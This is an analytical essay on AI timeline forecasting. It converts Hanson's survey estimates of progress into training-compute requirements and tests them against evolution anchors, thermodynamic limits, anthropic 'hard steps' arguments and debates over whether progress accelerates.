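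Xu and Shulman conclude that 10x growth can't last for 30 years, and on these numbers it couldn't last for ten. The compute requirement implied by the 2016 forecasts therefore depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, which the survey didn't ask about. The slow growth in the first table implies a requirement that developers are already approaching, while the growth of the 2010s implies one that nobody could ever pay for. Few respondents can have seen 10x growth for their whole time in the field, so the growth rate behind a typical answer probably lies between the two.

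### Years at the old pace and calendar years

Taken together, Xu and Shulman's two assumptions make compute grow by about 1.4x a year, or "the old pace" for short.

Training compute for the largest language models has grown much faster than that since 2020, at about 5x a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Longer training runs alone have contributed about 1.4x a year, as much as the old pace in total. A forecast in years at the old pace therefore has to be converted before it gives a date:

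calendar years = years at the old pace × log(old growth) / log(new growth)

If compute grows 5x a year instead of 1.4x, the ratio of the logarithms of the old and new rates is about 0.21, so each calendar year delivers almost five years of growth at the old pace. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much training compute as GPT-3. That increase took a little over five years and would have taken 22 at the old pace.

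The table shows how long it would take to get from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP to each requirement if growth stayed constant.

| Requirement | 1.4x a year (old pace) | 3x a year | 5x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 9 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^43 FLOP | 113 years | 34 years | 23 years | 16 years |
| 10^76 FLOP | 340 years | 103 years | 71 years | 49 years |

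The table includes a 3x column because 5x may be too high for the last few years. Internazionale gives 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in 2023 and almost 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra, which is growth of about 3x a year between the two models. The starting point matters much less, since starting from 10^27 instead of 5 × 10^26 shortens every wait in the 5x column by only five months. These figures don't account for whether anyone could pay for 23 years of growth at 5x, let alone 71.

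Hanson has made a similar conversion. In a post about "ems", his name for software emulations of human brains, he noted that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of progress amount to twenty doublings. If ems arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Xu and Shulman read this as suggesting that he measures the distance in growth of inputs rather than in years. The passage supports that reading, although he was counting doublings of the economy, and compute has grown much faster than the economy.

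What "36 years" means as a forecast therefore depends on how fast compute was growing while the respondents formed their impressions:

- If it was growing at the old pace of 1.4x a year, the requirement is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At 5x a year, developers would reach it in about two years, well before the survey's date of 2056.
- If it was already growing 5x a year, no conversion is needed and the date stays around 2056. The requirement is then about 10^48 FLOP.
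- If it was growing 10x a year, the requirement is 10^59 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year is slower than what the respondents were used to, so the date moves back to the early 2070s.

The same survey answer can thus imply dates more than 40 years apart, from about 2028 to the early 2070s. Converting Hanson's 372 years almost certainly shortens the wait, because compute grew much less than 5x a year over the two decades his respondents were judging.

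All of this assumes that progress depends on compute. Shah noted the possible objection that researchers might not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited compute. If progress is limited by their own thinking, faster growth in compute won't bring the date forward by much, and it could still take 36 years. Shah himself mostly thought that enough compute would be sufficient. Hanson has suggested that researchers may have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but can't explore most of them until hardware improves. If he is right, faster growth in compute also speeds up progress in algorithms, and counting orders of magnitude of compute makes more sense than counting years.

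## Could human-level AI really need that much compute?

Xu and Shulman test these requirements against evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence. If evolution got there with a certain amount of computation, people who are trying to build intelligence on purpose shouldn't need vastly more. In steps, the argument is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It did so with a finite amount of computation. Call this amount E.
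3. Engineers can aim directly at intelligence, and can copy evolution's method if they find nothing better, so they should not need vastly more than E.
4. The compute requirement is therefore not vastly more than E.
5. Extrapolating Hanson's survey while compute grows as it has in the past implies a requirement of 10^76 FLOP, which is vastly more than E.
6. So something in the extrapolation is wrong.

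This is an argument from absurdity, and it doesn't identify the mistake. The researchers' 5 percent could be a bad estimate, or equal steps of progress might not take equal multiples of compute. The argument doesn't require an exact value for E, only an upper limit below 10^76.

The idea behind step 3 predates the debate about Hanson's survey. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. In one version of the argument, intelligence can't be an extremely hard problem if evolution solved it by blind search, so engineers will find their own solution. In another, engineers run an evolutionary search on a fast enough computer, and only this version gives a number to compare with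 10^76.

Natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Large brains use energy and slow down growth, and an animal that is likely to die young gets little benefit from learning. Much of selection acts on unrelated traits, such as defences against parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid a lot of this waste and save many orders of magnitude of compute, but they can't say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

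On the other hand, engineers still can't match many things that living organisms do. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's timelines report, her team compared evolved and designed systems to see which were generally better. Natural systems often came out ahead, and Cotra adjusted for this by factors of about 10 to 1,000, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. If engineers needed 1,000 times as much computation as evolution, that could matter for the requirement of 10^43 FLOP implied by the 142-year forecast, but it would make almost no difference to a requirement of 10^76 FLOP.

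Rerunning evolution might also take too much energy for anyone to try. In Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield estimated that simulating and testing a single system of human complexity would take 0.1 exajoules (10^17 joules). He multiplied this by a million, a factor he called very optimistic, to cover all the individuals, generations, species and failed attempts. The total is about 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate. But the argument from absurdity uses the search only to set an upper limit on what human-level AI could require, so nobody has to carry it out.

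### The evolution anchor

Cotra's report contains the best-known estimate of E. In Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, "TAI" stands for transformative AI, and an anchor is a biological quantity that serves as a guide to the compute requirement. The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first animals with neurons. She multiplies three rough figures:

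- Time: nervous systems appeared somewhere between 600 million and a billion years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds.
- Number of animals: about 10^21 alive at any moment, based on the number of nematodes, a group of tiny worms.
- Computation per animal: about 10^4 FLOP a second, her guess for one nematode.

The animals together do 10^25 FLOP a second, and over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

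Large brains would not add much to the estimate, so using worms for the average animal is less odd than it looks. The 7 billion people alive at the time of her report, at 10^15 FLOP a second each, together do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a second, slightly less than the worms' total. There were also no people for most of evolutionary history, when tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now.

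The 142-year forecast implies that human-level AI needs 10^43 FLOP, which is 100 times the anchor. The 372-year forecast implies 10^76 FLOP, which is 10^35 times the anchor, or as much computation as the whole history of animal life on 10^35 planets.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation eight years earlier, counting neurons instead of animals. They assigned the world's 10^19 insects 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals. That gives 10^25 neurons. The cost of simulating one depends on how much detail matters:

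| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Total over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1–10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic, with many compartments | 1–12 billion | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The totals in the last column follow from their inputs. The source expresses the result as the speed a computer would need to get through the billion years in one year, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP a second. The upper figure agrees with the table, but the lower one should be about 10^34.

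With very simple neuron models, Shulman and Bostrom's total is 3,000 times Cotra's. A nematode like the laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so Cotra is in effect counting 3 × 10^23 neurons at about 30 FLOP a second each. Shulman and Bostrom count about 30 times as many neurons, allow 30 times as much compute for each, and assume a period three times as long. None of these differences is unreasonable, so 10^41 could easily be too low by a factor of several thousand. The most detailed neuron models raise the total by another seven orders of magnitude, but it is still 10^24 times smaller than 10^76.

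### How much computation sunlight could pay for

Physics gives a separate limit that doesn't require counting animals or neurons. Erasing a bit of information leaves a memory with fewer possible states, which lowers its entropy. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy to go somewhere, so the erasure releases heat. Landauer's principle gives the least energy this can take:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

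Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The limit for everything that sunlight could have powered on Earth follows in three steps:

1. At 300 K, roughly the temperature of Earth's surface, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.
2. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Over its 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10^17 seconds, that comes to 2.5 × 10^34 joules. This is slightly too high, because the young Sun was dimmer.
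3. Multiplying the two gives about 9 × 10^54 erasures, or roughly 10^55.

A FLOP erases several bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* (2025) uses about ten bits per FLOP for calculations with 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit to 10^54 FLOP. For 32-bit numbers, *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) gives a minimum of roughly 10^-19 joules per FLOP, so the same sunlight could power at most 2.5 × 10^53 FLOP.

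10^76 FLOP is at least 10^22 times as much computation as all the sunlight in Earth's history could have powered. Even the Sun's entire output would be far too little. Over 4.5 billion years, the Sun has emitted about 5.5 × 10^43 joules. A computer kept as cold as deep space, at 2.7 K, could perform 2 × 10^66 bit erasures with that energy. At ten erasures per FLOP, a run of 10^76 FLOP would take the energy that about 50 billion Suns emit in 4.5 billion years.

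Landauer's principle applies only to operations that discard information. Forethought notes that a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle do more computation than the limit allows. But there is no sign that nervous systems work this way, so the possibility barely raises the estimate of how much computation evolution did.

The Landauer limit doesn't rule out 10^43 FLOP. At that limit, 10^43 FLOP with 32-bit numbers would use as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in about two months. Chips from around 2025 would need 180,000 years of that sunlight at 8-bit precision and 18 million years at 32-bit precision.

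### Estimating evolution's computation from its energy

The sunlight limit is far above the amount of computation evolution could have done, because most of the energy in sunlight never reaches a nervous system. The forecaster Ege Erdil started from the same physics and tried to correct for this. His estimate appears in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and the discussion below it. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

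Earth absorbs and radiates away about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 K, the minimum cost of an erasure is about 3 × 10^-23 joules, so this energy allows 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then makes four deductions:

| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| A FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2–3 |
| Real physical systems need more than the minimum energy | 4–5 |
| Evolution used only a small part of Earth's energy | 2–3 |
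| Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |

These four deductions bring the total down to about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The billion-year total ranges from 10^46 FLOP if all four are at the low end to 10^43 if all are at the high end.

The deduction for energy use looks about right. According to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, all plants, crops, ocean plankton and solar panels together capture about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed at the surface. That is a deduction of 2.3 orders of magnitude. Only a small part of the energy that plants capture reaches an animal's nervous system.

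Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a real human. They compare the FLOP a brain performs with either the energy the brain uses or all the food a person eats. A human, they reason, gets more computation out of a joule than the average joule of sunlight ever produced. Their results are:

| Conversion from energy to FLOP | Best guess | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
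| Landauer's principle | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Energy used by the brain | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 |
| Food eaten | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |

Both upper limits based on human efficiency are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, but they probably shouldn't be treated as strict limits. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP a second on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, all the energy Earth absorbed in a billion years would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over three million times the review's upper limit for the brain. That limit presumably also excludes energy that no animal used, and how much to exclude is open to argument. The review is an unpolished draft, and it describes its conversion from energy to FLOP as weird and possibly flawed.

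A more cautious version assumes that every joule plants and plankton captured went through a nervous system as efficient as a human brain. Taking 0.5 percent of 2 × 10^47 gives 10^45 FLOP, the same as Erdil's estimate. The largest remaining uncertainty is how much computation the brain does. Ahuja and Schmidt report published estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The highest is close to the number of erasures per second that 20 watts would allow at Landauer's limit, and using it would raise the result to about 10^52 FLOP.

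By any of these methods, evolution's computation falls far below 10^76 FLOP. They disagree about whether it falls above or below 10^43.

### Did evolution get its environment for free?

Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, and repeating the process on a computer would require simulating that world. When Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo to play Go, for example, the computer had to keep track of the board as well as run the player. The researcher Nuño Sempere raised this objection, and Jennifer Lin made a similar one.

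The compute that simulating the world adds depends on how detailed the world has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate it for two of Sempere's examples. Running the video game Minecraft for the whole period would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and an atmospheric simulation of the kind used in climate research would take 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP for the nervous systems. But these figures are for a single copy of the world. Giving each of the 10^21 animals its own Minecraft world would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, far more than the original estimate.

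A shared world would need much less computation. If the environment gets as much computation as the nervous systems, the total only doubles. The environment would then have 10^25 FLOP a second for Earth's surface, or about 2 × 10^12 for each ten-metre square. One modern gaming graphics card can do many times that, so each square could have fairly detailed physics. It is hard to say whether that would be enough for intelligence to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that would suffice, and gave up.

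*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection much further. Natural selection changes DNA, and an animal's DNA spreads because of everything that affects its survival, including its heart, its digestion and the weather. On this view, there is no reason to count only neurons, so the right total is the compute needed to simulate every molecule. The post assumes one FLOP a second for each atom, with 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, and a factor of a million for other life and the environment. It gives the total as 10^70 FLOP, but over 10^16 seconds these figures multiply to 10^60, as Ahuja and Schmidt also found.

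Even the mistaken 10^70 is a million times smaller than 10^76. But one FLOP a second per atom is far too low. Molecular simulations usually advance about a femtosecond per step, so each simulated second takes about 10^15 steps. Even one FLOP per atom per step would raise the estimate from 10^60 to 10^75 FLOP, and each step takes many operations. An atom-by-atom simulation of all life on Earth could therefore exceed 10^76 FLOP.

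This is also more than the sunlight limit allows, which is possible because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself. Molecules that collide in a pond are not erasing bits, but a computer that works out where they go has to do arithmetic for each of them.

The 10^76 FLOP figure is defensible on these grounds only if human-level AI is impossible without tracking atoms. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. An artificial environment could test reasoning directly and leave out most of the physics. Cotra also expects the model to need more compute than its environment. The environment needs almost no compute when a model works with text, code or video, and about as much as the agent when an agent plays video games.

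That is a good reason to expect AI to need less compute than a copy of evolution. It doesn't prove that 10^41 FLOP is a safe upper limit, because a search that has to repeat what evolution did may still need a rich environment. Underestimating the compute for that environment by a factor of 100 would undo the argument against a requirement of 10^43 FLOP.

### Was Earth just lucky?

Evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth only by extraordinary luck. In that case, repeating the same amount of computation would almost certainly not produce it again. We can't tell from our existence whether evolution was that lucky, because any beings who ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

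Shulman and Bostrom consider whether intelligence is easy to evolve, appearing on most planets that have life, or hard, appearing on perhaps only 1 in 10^1000. In either case, people on Earth would see a history in which intelligence evolved.

How much people can still infer depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all possible observers. They are then much more likely to be in a universe with many observers, which strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Some philosophers object that this nearly settles the question before anyone has looked at the evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Their existence is then no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves,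 and the details of Earth's history matter more.

Complex intelligence evolved several times. Octopuses use tools, remember things and communicate by sight, yet their last common ancestor with humans lived about 560 million years ago and had only a very primitive nervous system. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million. If this level of intelligence required extraordinary luck, we would not expect to find it on several separate branches. Selection effects can explain such luck among our own ancestors, but not among the ancestors of octopuses.

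The evidence is limited in two ways. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and the common ancestor could have had a rare design that was unusually easy to extend. In slides on the same question, Shulman allows that the hard part could be getting from the intelligence of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to that of a human, a step only humans have made.

Timing can help us judge how hard the step from ape to human was. Suppose someone has an hour to open two locks by guessing, and one lock takes ten hours on average and the other a thousand. Almost every attempt fails, but in the rare successes each lock takes about 20 minutes, leaving about 20 minutes to spare. When an attempt succeeds, every hard step tends to take about as long as the time left at the end, however hard it was.

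Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, which suggests that if life had to get through a series of hard steps, each probably took about a billion years and there were about five of them. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago. That is far too short for a typical hard step, so the larger human brain was probably not one.

Erdil uses the same model to estimate how much more computation evolution would have needed without the luck. If there are N hard steps, a planet's chance of completing them in a short time T rises in proportion to T^N. He takes a chance of about 1 in 10^20 per planet from Hanson's work on alien civilisations. Multiplying the time by 10^(20/N) multiplies this chance by 10^20, which raises it to roughly even odds. The last column of the table reverses the calculation and shows how unlikely intelligence would have to be for the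 requirement to reach 10^76.

| Hard steps | Extra computation | Anchor of 10^41 becomes | Chance per planet that would give 10^76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 | 1 in 10^35 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 | 1 in 10^70 |
| 5 | 10^4 | 10^45 | 1 in 10^175 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 | 1 in 10^350 |

Hanson's central figure, as Erdil uses it, is around ten steps, which would bring the anchor to the 10^43 of the 142-year forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt quote a median of six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude.

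Even this may be too much, because not every hard step matters for AI. The origin of life or of complex cells could have been extremely unlikely, but engineers don't have to repeat either. Only steps in the evolution of nervous systems add to the compute needed to build a mind. Recent research described in *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) also suggests that the hard steps were less improbable than the original theory implied.

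The objection can't be ruled out completely. Erdil points out that an infinite universe would contain a planet like ours however small the chance, so there is no limit to how lucky Earth could have been. A commenter on his post argued that anchoring on evolution's total computation fails to explain why deep learning has worked so well. Erdil replied that training compute had grown by only six or seven orders of magnitude in a decade, which he thought was weak evidence against a requirement of 10^40 FLOP.

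The commenter's point has since become stronger. GPT-5 scored 57 percent on Hendrycks' test of general intelligence when the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger than that. If most human abilities required luck on the scale of 1 in 10^35, nobody should have got this far with so little compute. The missing abilities, such as long-term memory, could be much harder than the others, but there is no particular reason to expect any of them to need another 49 orders of magnitude of compute.

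### What if compute isn't the bottleneck?

Shah noted the objection that progress depends mainly on researchers' ideas. If so, 10^76 FLOP is just the amount of compute that would be reached after 372 years of growth, not the amount human-level AI requires. Showing that human-level AI needs less compute would not refute the forecast, because the forecaster never claimed it needed that much.

The best reply to someone who believes the long forecast is Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that progress comes from new kinds of methods, and that adding computing power to old ones doesn't replace them. By the reasoning of Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, nobody could have turned Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3 by running it on a bigger computer. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he expects new methods to produce human-level AI much sooner, while Lin thinks the necessary breakthroughs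 could take well over 30 years. The same objection to compute-based forecasting can therefore support either short or long timelines.

Shulman, like Hanson, answers that new methods mostly follow growth in compute. He adds that over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few.

Chess programs give some support to both sides. Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. A comparison with a later engine found that modern software would have needed about 50 times less compute to win, while modern hardware would have made the same win far more than 1,000 times cheaper, so by this measure hardware contributed more. But no realistic amount of extra hardware would have brought the 1995 software to the 2015 level, so better software was also necessary. For recent AI models, *Recent and forecasted rates of software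 and hardware* cites two estimates that software accounts for about half of progress.

If half of progress comes from software, a forecaster could reasonably say that the 372 years are needed partly for software research, and that 10^76 FLOP overstates the compute the forecast implies.

The evolution argument is still a problem for a forecast based purely on ideas. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without any ideas, so researchers with enough compute could do the same without understanding how the result works.

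Under Xu and Shulman's growth assumptions, the largest training run would reach the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP after about 124 years, in 2144, and Erdil's 10^45 FLOP about 28 years later. For the remaining two centuries of the forecast, developers could repeat all of evolution's computation in a single run, and eventually many times over. The original forecast would come true only if none of these runs produced human-level AI.

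The forecaster can avoid this implication by assuming that compute stops growing, which it would have to do long before 10^76. Researchers would then have to find better methods without the steady hardware growth they had in the past. They might still take 372 years, or much longer, but that estimate would no longer be an extrapolation of past progress, which depended partly on hardware growth.

### Which forecasts the argument affects

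For practical purposes, the argument rules out 10^76 FLOP as a requirement. The figure is 10^31 times Erdil's estimate of evolution's computation and at least 10^22 times the sunlight limit. To believe it, someone would have to think that AI needs a world simulated atom by atom, or that Earth was far luckier than anything in its history suggests. The 372-year timeline could still be right if ideas are the bottleneck, but then the forecaster needs a separate reason to expect progress to stay slow.

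The 10^43 FLOP implied by the 142-year forecast is much harder to dismiss. It is 100 times Cotra's anchor but a hundredth of Erdil's estimate. Estimates of evolution's computation based on Shulman and Bostrom's neuron counts range from a thirtieth of this figure to several hundred million times it. Either ten hard steps or a moderately compute-intensive environment would also raise Cotra's anchor to this level.

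Xu and Shulman call a requirement of 10^43 more arguable but still extremely high. It would mean that engineers get almost no advantage from their ability to design things, and that larger models improve much more slowly with compute than deep learning models have so far. Those are good reasons to think the requirement is lower, but they rest on what engineers can do better than evolution, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much compute that saves.

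The 36-year forecast implies a requirement of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 5 × 10^12 times less than the evolution anchor, so it can't be dismissed as absurdly large. It could easily be too small, and the comparison with evolution can't rule that out because it only provides an upper limit.

An upper limit can still change a forecast. Suppose someone spreads their belief about the requirement evenly over every order of magnitude between Grok 4's compute and the highest figure they consider possible. If that figure is 10^76, the range spans 49 orders of magnitude, and each gets about a 2 percent chance. Lowering it to 10^41 leaves only 14, with about a 7 percent chance each. The next thousandfold increase in compute would then have about a 21 percent chance of being enough, compared with 6 percent under the higher limit. At 5x a year, that increase would take a little over four years.

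## Why might the last part of the way take less time than the first?

Xu and Shulman think linear extrapolation gives an absurd requirement of 10^76 FLOP because the percentages are misleading. A researcher can honestly say that a field has covered 5 percent of the distance at a steady pace, and the field can still cover the other 95 percent much faster.

### Ten percent of the way to $10 billion

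In their example, someone deposits $1 in a savings account that grows 10 percent a year and reaches $10 billion after about 242 years. The table shows two ways to measure the account's progress.

| Year | Balance | Share of the dollars | Share of the orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $10 | 0.0000001% | 10% |
| 121 | $100,000 | 0.001% | 50% |
| 217 | $1 billion | 10% | 90% |
| 234 | $5 billion | 50% | 97% |
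| 242 | $10 billion | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the owner looks at the balance in year 217, sees a tenth of the target, and does the same division as Hanson. If a tenth took 217 years, the whole should take 2,174, which is about nine times the actual time. The estimate of the remaining wait is even further off, at 1,957 years instead of 24. Counting orders of magnitude avoids this error. By that count, the account is a tenth of the way when it holds $10, which takes 24 years, and ten times that is about right for the total.

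The answer depends on which column a researcher's "5 percent" resembles. If it is like the last column, each equal step of progress multiplies the required compute by the same factor, so Hanson's straight line is right and 57 orders of magnitude remain. If it is more like the dollar column, far fewer remain.

The dollar column can't be quite right either. Suppose judged ability were proportional to compute, and a thousandfold increase in compute over 20 years had brought a field to 5 percent of human level in 2012. The field would then have needed only 20 times more compute, which takes less than nine years at that growth rate, so it would have reached human level in 2021.

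### Progress that comes mostly at the end

Xu and Shulman propose something in between. They expect judged progress to speed up as inputs grow, with more of it falling in the last few orders of magnitude. They don't say how much more, but a simple calculation shows how much the forecast depends on it. Suppose the first thousandfold increase in compute takes a field 5 percent of the way, and each further thousandfold increase brings some fixed multiple of the progress before it.

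| Progress from each thousandfold increase, relative to the previous one | Orders of magnitude left | Years left, at a thousandfold every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 57 | 380 |
| 1.1 times | 32 | 211 |
| 1.5 times | 15 | 98 |
| 2 times | 10 | 68 |
| 3 times | 7 | 48 |

Even the mildest acceleration in the table removes 25 orders of magnitude from the requirement, and a researcher would be unlikely to notice it. In the row where progress doubles, the first 5 percent splits into about 2.1 percent in the first ten years and 2.9 percent in the next ten. Hanson's respondents could truthfully have reported no noticeable acceleration, and his forecast would still be more than 300 years too long.

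"Steady progress" over a single career is therefore weak evidence for a straight line over several centuries. But it is no evidence for any particular row of the table either. The table could equally have shown progress slowing down, and if each thousandfold increase brought less progress than the one before, the wait would be longer than 380 years.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Xu and Shulman's main reason for expecting acceleration comes from brains. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Now imagine an AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee. It could not read, follow a conversation or keep accounts, and few people would call it 90 percent of the way to human-level AI. Yet chimpanzees are further along than that by either measure of what it took to produce them:

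- Time: nervous systems are at least 600 million years old, and the human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 million years ago. About 99 percent of the time had already passed.
- Brain size: the worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and a human about 86 billion, a difference of 8.5 orders of magnitude. A factor of three is half an order of magnitude, which puts the chimpanzee about 94 percent of the way.

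An observer six million years ago who rated apes at 20 percent of human ability, and assumed progress would continue at the same average rate, would have forecast that reaching human ability would take another 2.4 billion years rather than six million.

The 20 percent is invented, and Xu and Shulman's rating of "a lot less than 90%" is also a guess. Such ratings depend on who makes them. Someone who works on robot hands might be very impressed by a machine that could climb and handle fruit like a chimpanzee. Brain size is a crude stand-in for compute. Elephants have larger brains than people do, so human evolution involved more than adding neurons.

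Hanson explains the gap differently. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he follows what he takes to be the standard account, in which a single human without culture isn't much better than a chimpanzee. Human ancestors became slightly better at watching and copying others and at controlling their hands and voices. At some point these improvements passed a threshold, and people could accumulate innovations from one generation to the next. That accumulation produced most of the difference we see today.

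This is still a case of large gains from a small change, so it partly supports Xu and Shulman. But it makes the comparison harder to apply to AI. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, so they may already have most of the benefit that culture gave humans, and may not make another jump of that kind.

The comparison also doesn't show how far along AI is. It is reassuring about the last factor of three only if AI is already near the chimpanzee's position. In 2019, computers with as much raw power as an insect's brain already existed, but Hanson doubted that researchers could match even insects, which do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

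### Hanson's case for steady gains

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, agrees that computers improve exponentially but thinks the practical results arrive at a roughly constant rate. He notes that computers had by then been taking over jobs for about seventy years. Their raw power had grown by many orders of magnitude, but the rate at which people lost jobs to machines had stayed modest and fairly constant. He attributes this to enormous differences in how much computing power jobs require.

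Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed to automate a job ranges over 50 orders of magnitude, with 2 percent of jobs in each. Every tenfold improvement in computers then automates another 2 percent of jobs. If each tenfold improvement takes 7.7 years, automating all the jobs takes 385 years. Although hardware improves exponentially, the share of jobs automated grows linearly, so the last half takes as long as the first.

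Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, uses the same idea to argue against Martin Ford, a software engineer who warned that automation would soon leave most adults without work. Ford's fear makes sense if many jobs need about the same computing power, because they would all be automated at once when computers reached that level. Hanson replies that seventy years of steady displacement give no reason to expect many jobs to be automated together soon. He also bet $1,200, at odds of 12 to 1, that labour's share of US income would not drop below 40 percent by 2025. Workers still received more than half of US income that year.

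A serious problem with spreading jobs over so many orders of magnitude is that people do all of them with the same kind of brain. Many jobs also rely on vision and hand control, which take up a large part of it. If computing power were the only obstacle, a computer as powerful as the brain should be able to do nearly everything, and requirements would cluster just below that level. Hanson can answer that power is not the only obstacle, as the insect example suggests. But then automating jobs also depends on better software, and he needs a reason to expect software to improve steadily too.

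His reason is that better hardware produces better algorithms. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, he starts from a coincidence. Large companies with huge factories make chips, while scattered researchers work out algorithms, yet the two have improved at similar rates:

| Problem | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Production planning, 15 years | 1,000-fold | 43,000-fold |
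| Sparse linear systems, 25 years | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| Motion of many bodies under gravity, 30 years | 10^7 | 10^10 |

In each row, algorithms gained about one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as hardware. Hanson attributes this to faster computers letting researchers test more of their ideas. Alternatively, researchers may already know better algorithms that are only worthwhile on bigger machines.

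He predicts from this that progress should slow for algorithms that work one step after another, but not for those that do many steps at once, because chips had stopped getting much faster at sequential work while their capacity for parallel work kept improving. Deep learning, which relies on parallel work, has since had the most spectacular gains, so the prediction looks good so far. This is a weak test, though, because money and researchers also moved to deep learning.

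The blog post *AGI Timelines* (2016) objects that two things can grow at the same rate because one causes the other or because a third factor drives both, and that the study Hanson relies on doesn't address causes. The post puts his explanation at less than 50 percent likely, and gives about a 15 percent chance that he is basically right about when ordinary AI will arrive.

If Hanson is right about both jobs and algorithms, it makes sense to measure the distance to human-level AI in doublings of the economy, as he does, because the economy pays for the hardware. Getting there would still take many doublings, and each would bring roughly as much progress as the one before.

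### Many small tools

Hanson's view of intelligence would also explain why the last part is no easier. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he says that minds are smart because they contain many tools, most of them useful for only some tasks. He compares this with industry, where most innovation consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives improved in small steps, and even the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. In academic research, too, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. If intelligence is similar, a field that has found 5 percent of the tools must still find the other 95 percent, and no single discovery will replace them.

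This is also why Hanson prefers a veteran's estimate of past progress to anyone's forecast of a date. He says people who think about AI in general tend to use simple theories and forget the details, while someone who has spent 20 years on one problem remembers every remaining obstacle. He also notes that for more than five decades, AI researchers who volunteered public forecasts had been putting human-level AI about 30 years away, so the early forecasts were clearly wrong.

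He told The Blaze that he read about impressive AI demonstrations in 1983, concluded that human-level AI must be near, and left graduate school for Silicon Valley. Similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. He now expects AGI around 2150 at the earliest, more than two centuries before the 2392 estimate from his survey.

However, Econlib (2011) responded to Hanson's claim that automation is only "slowly chipping away" at human jobs by pointing out that a long S-curve looks straight near the bottom. We would see the same decades of steady displacement whether the trend stayed linear or later turned upwards.

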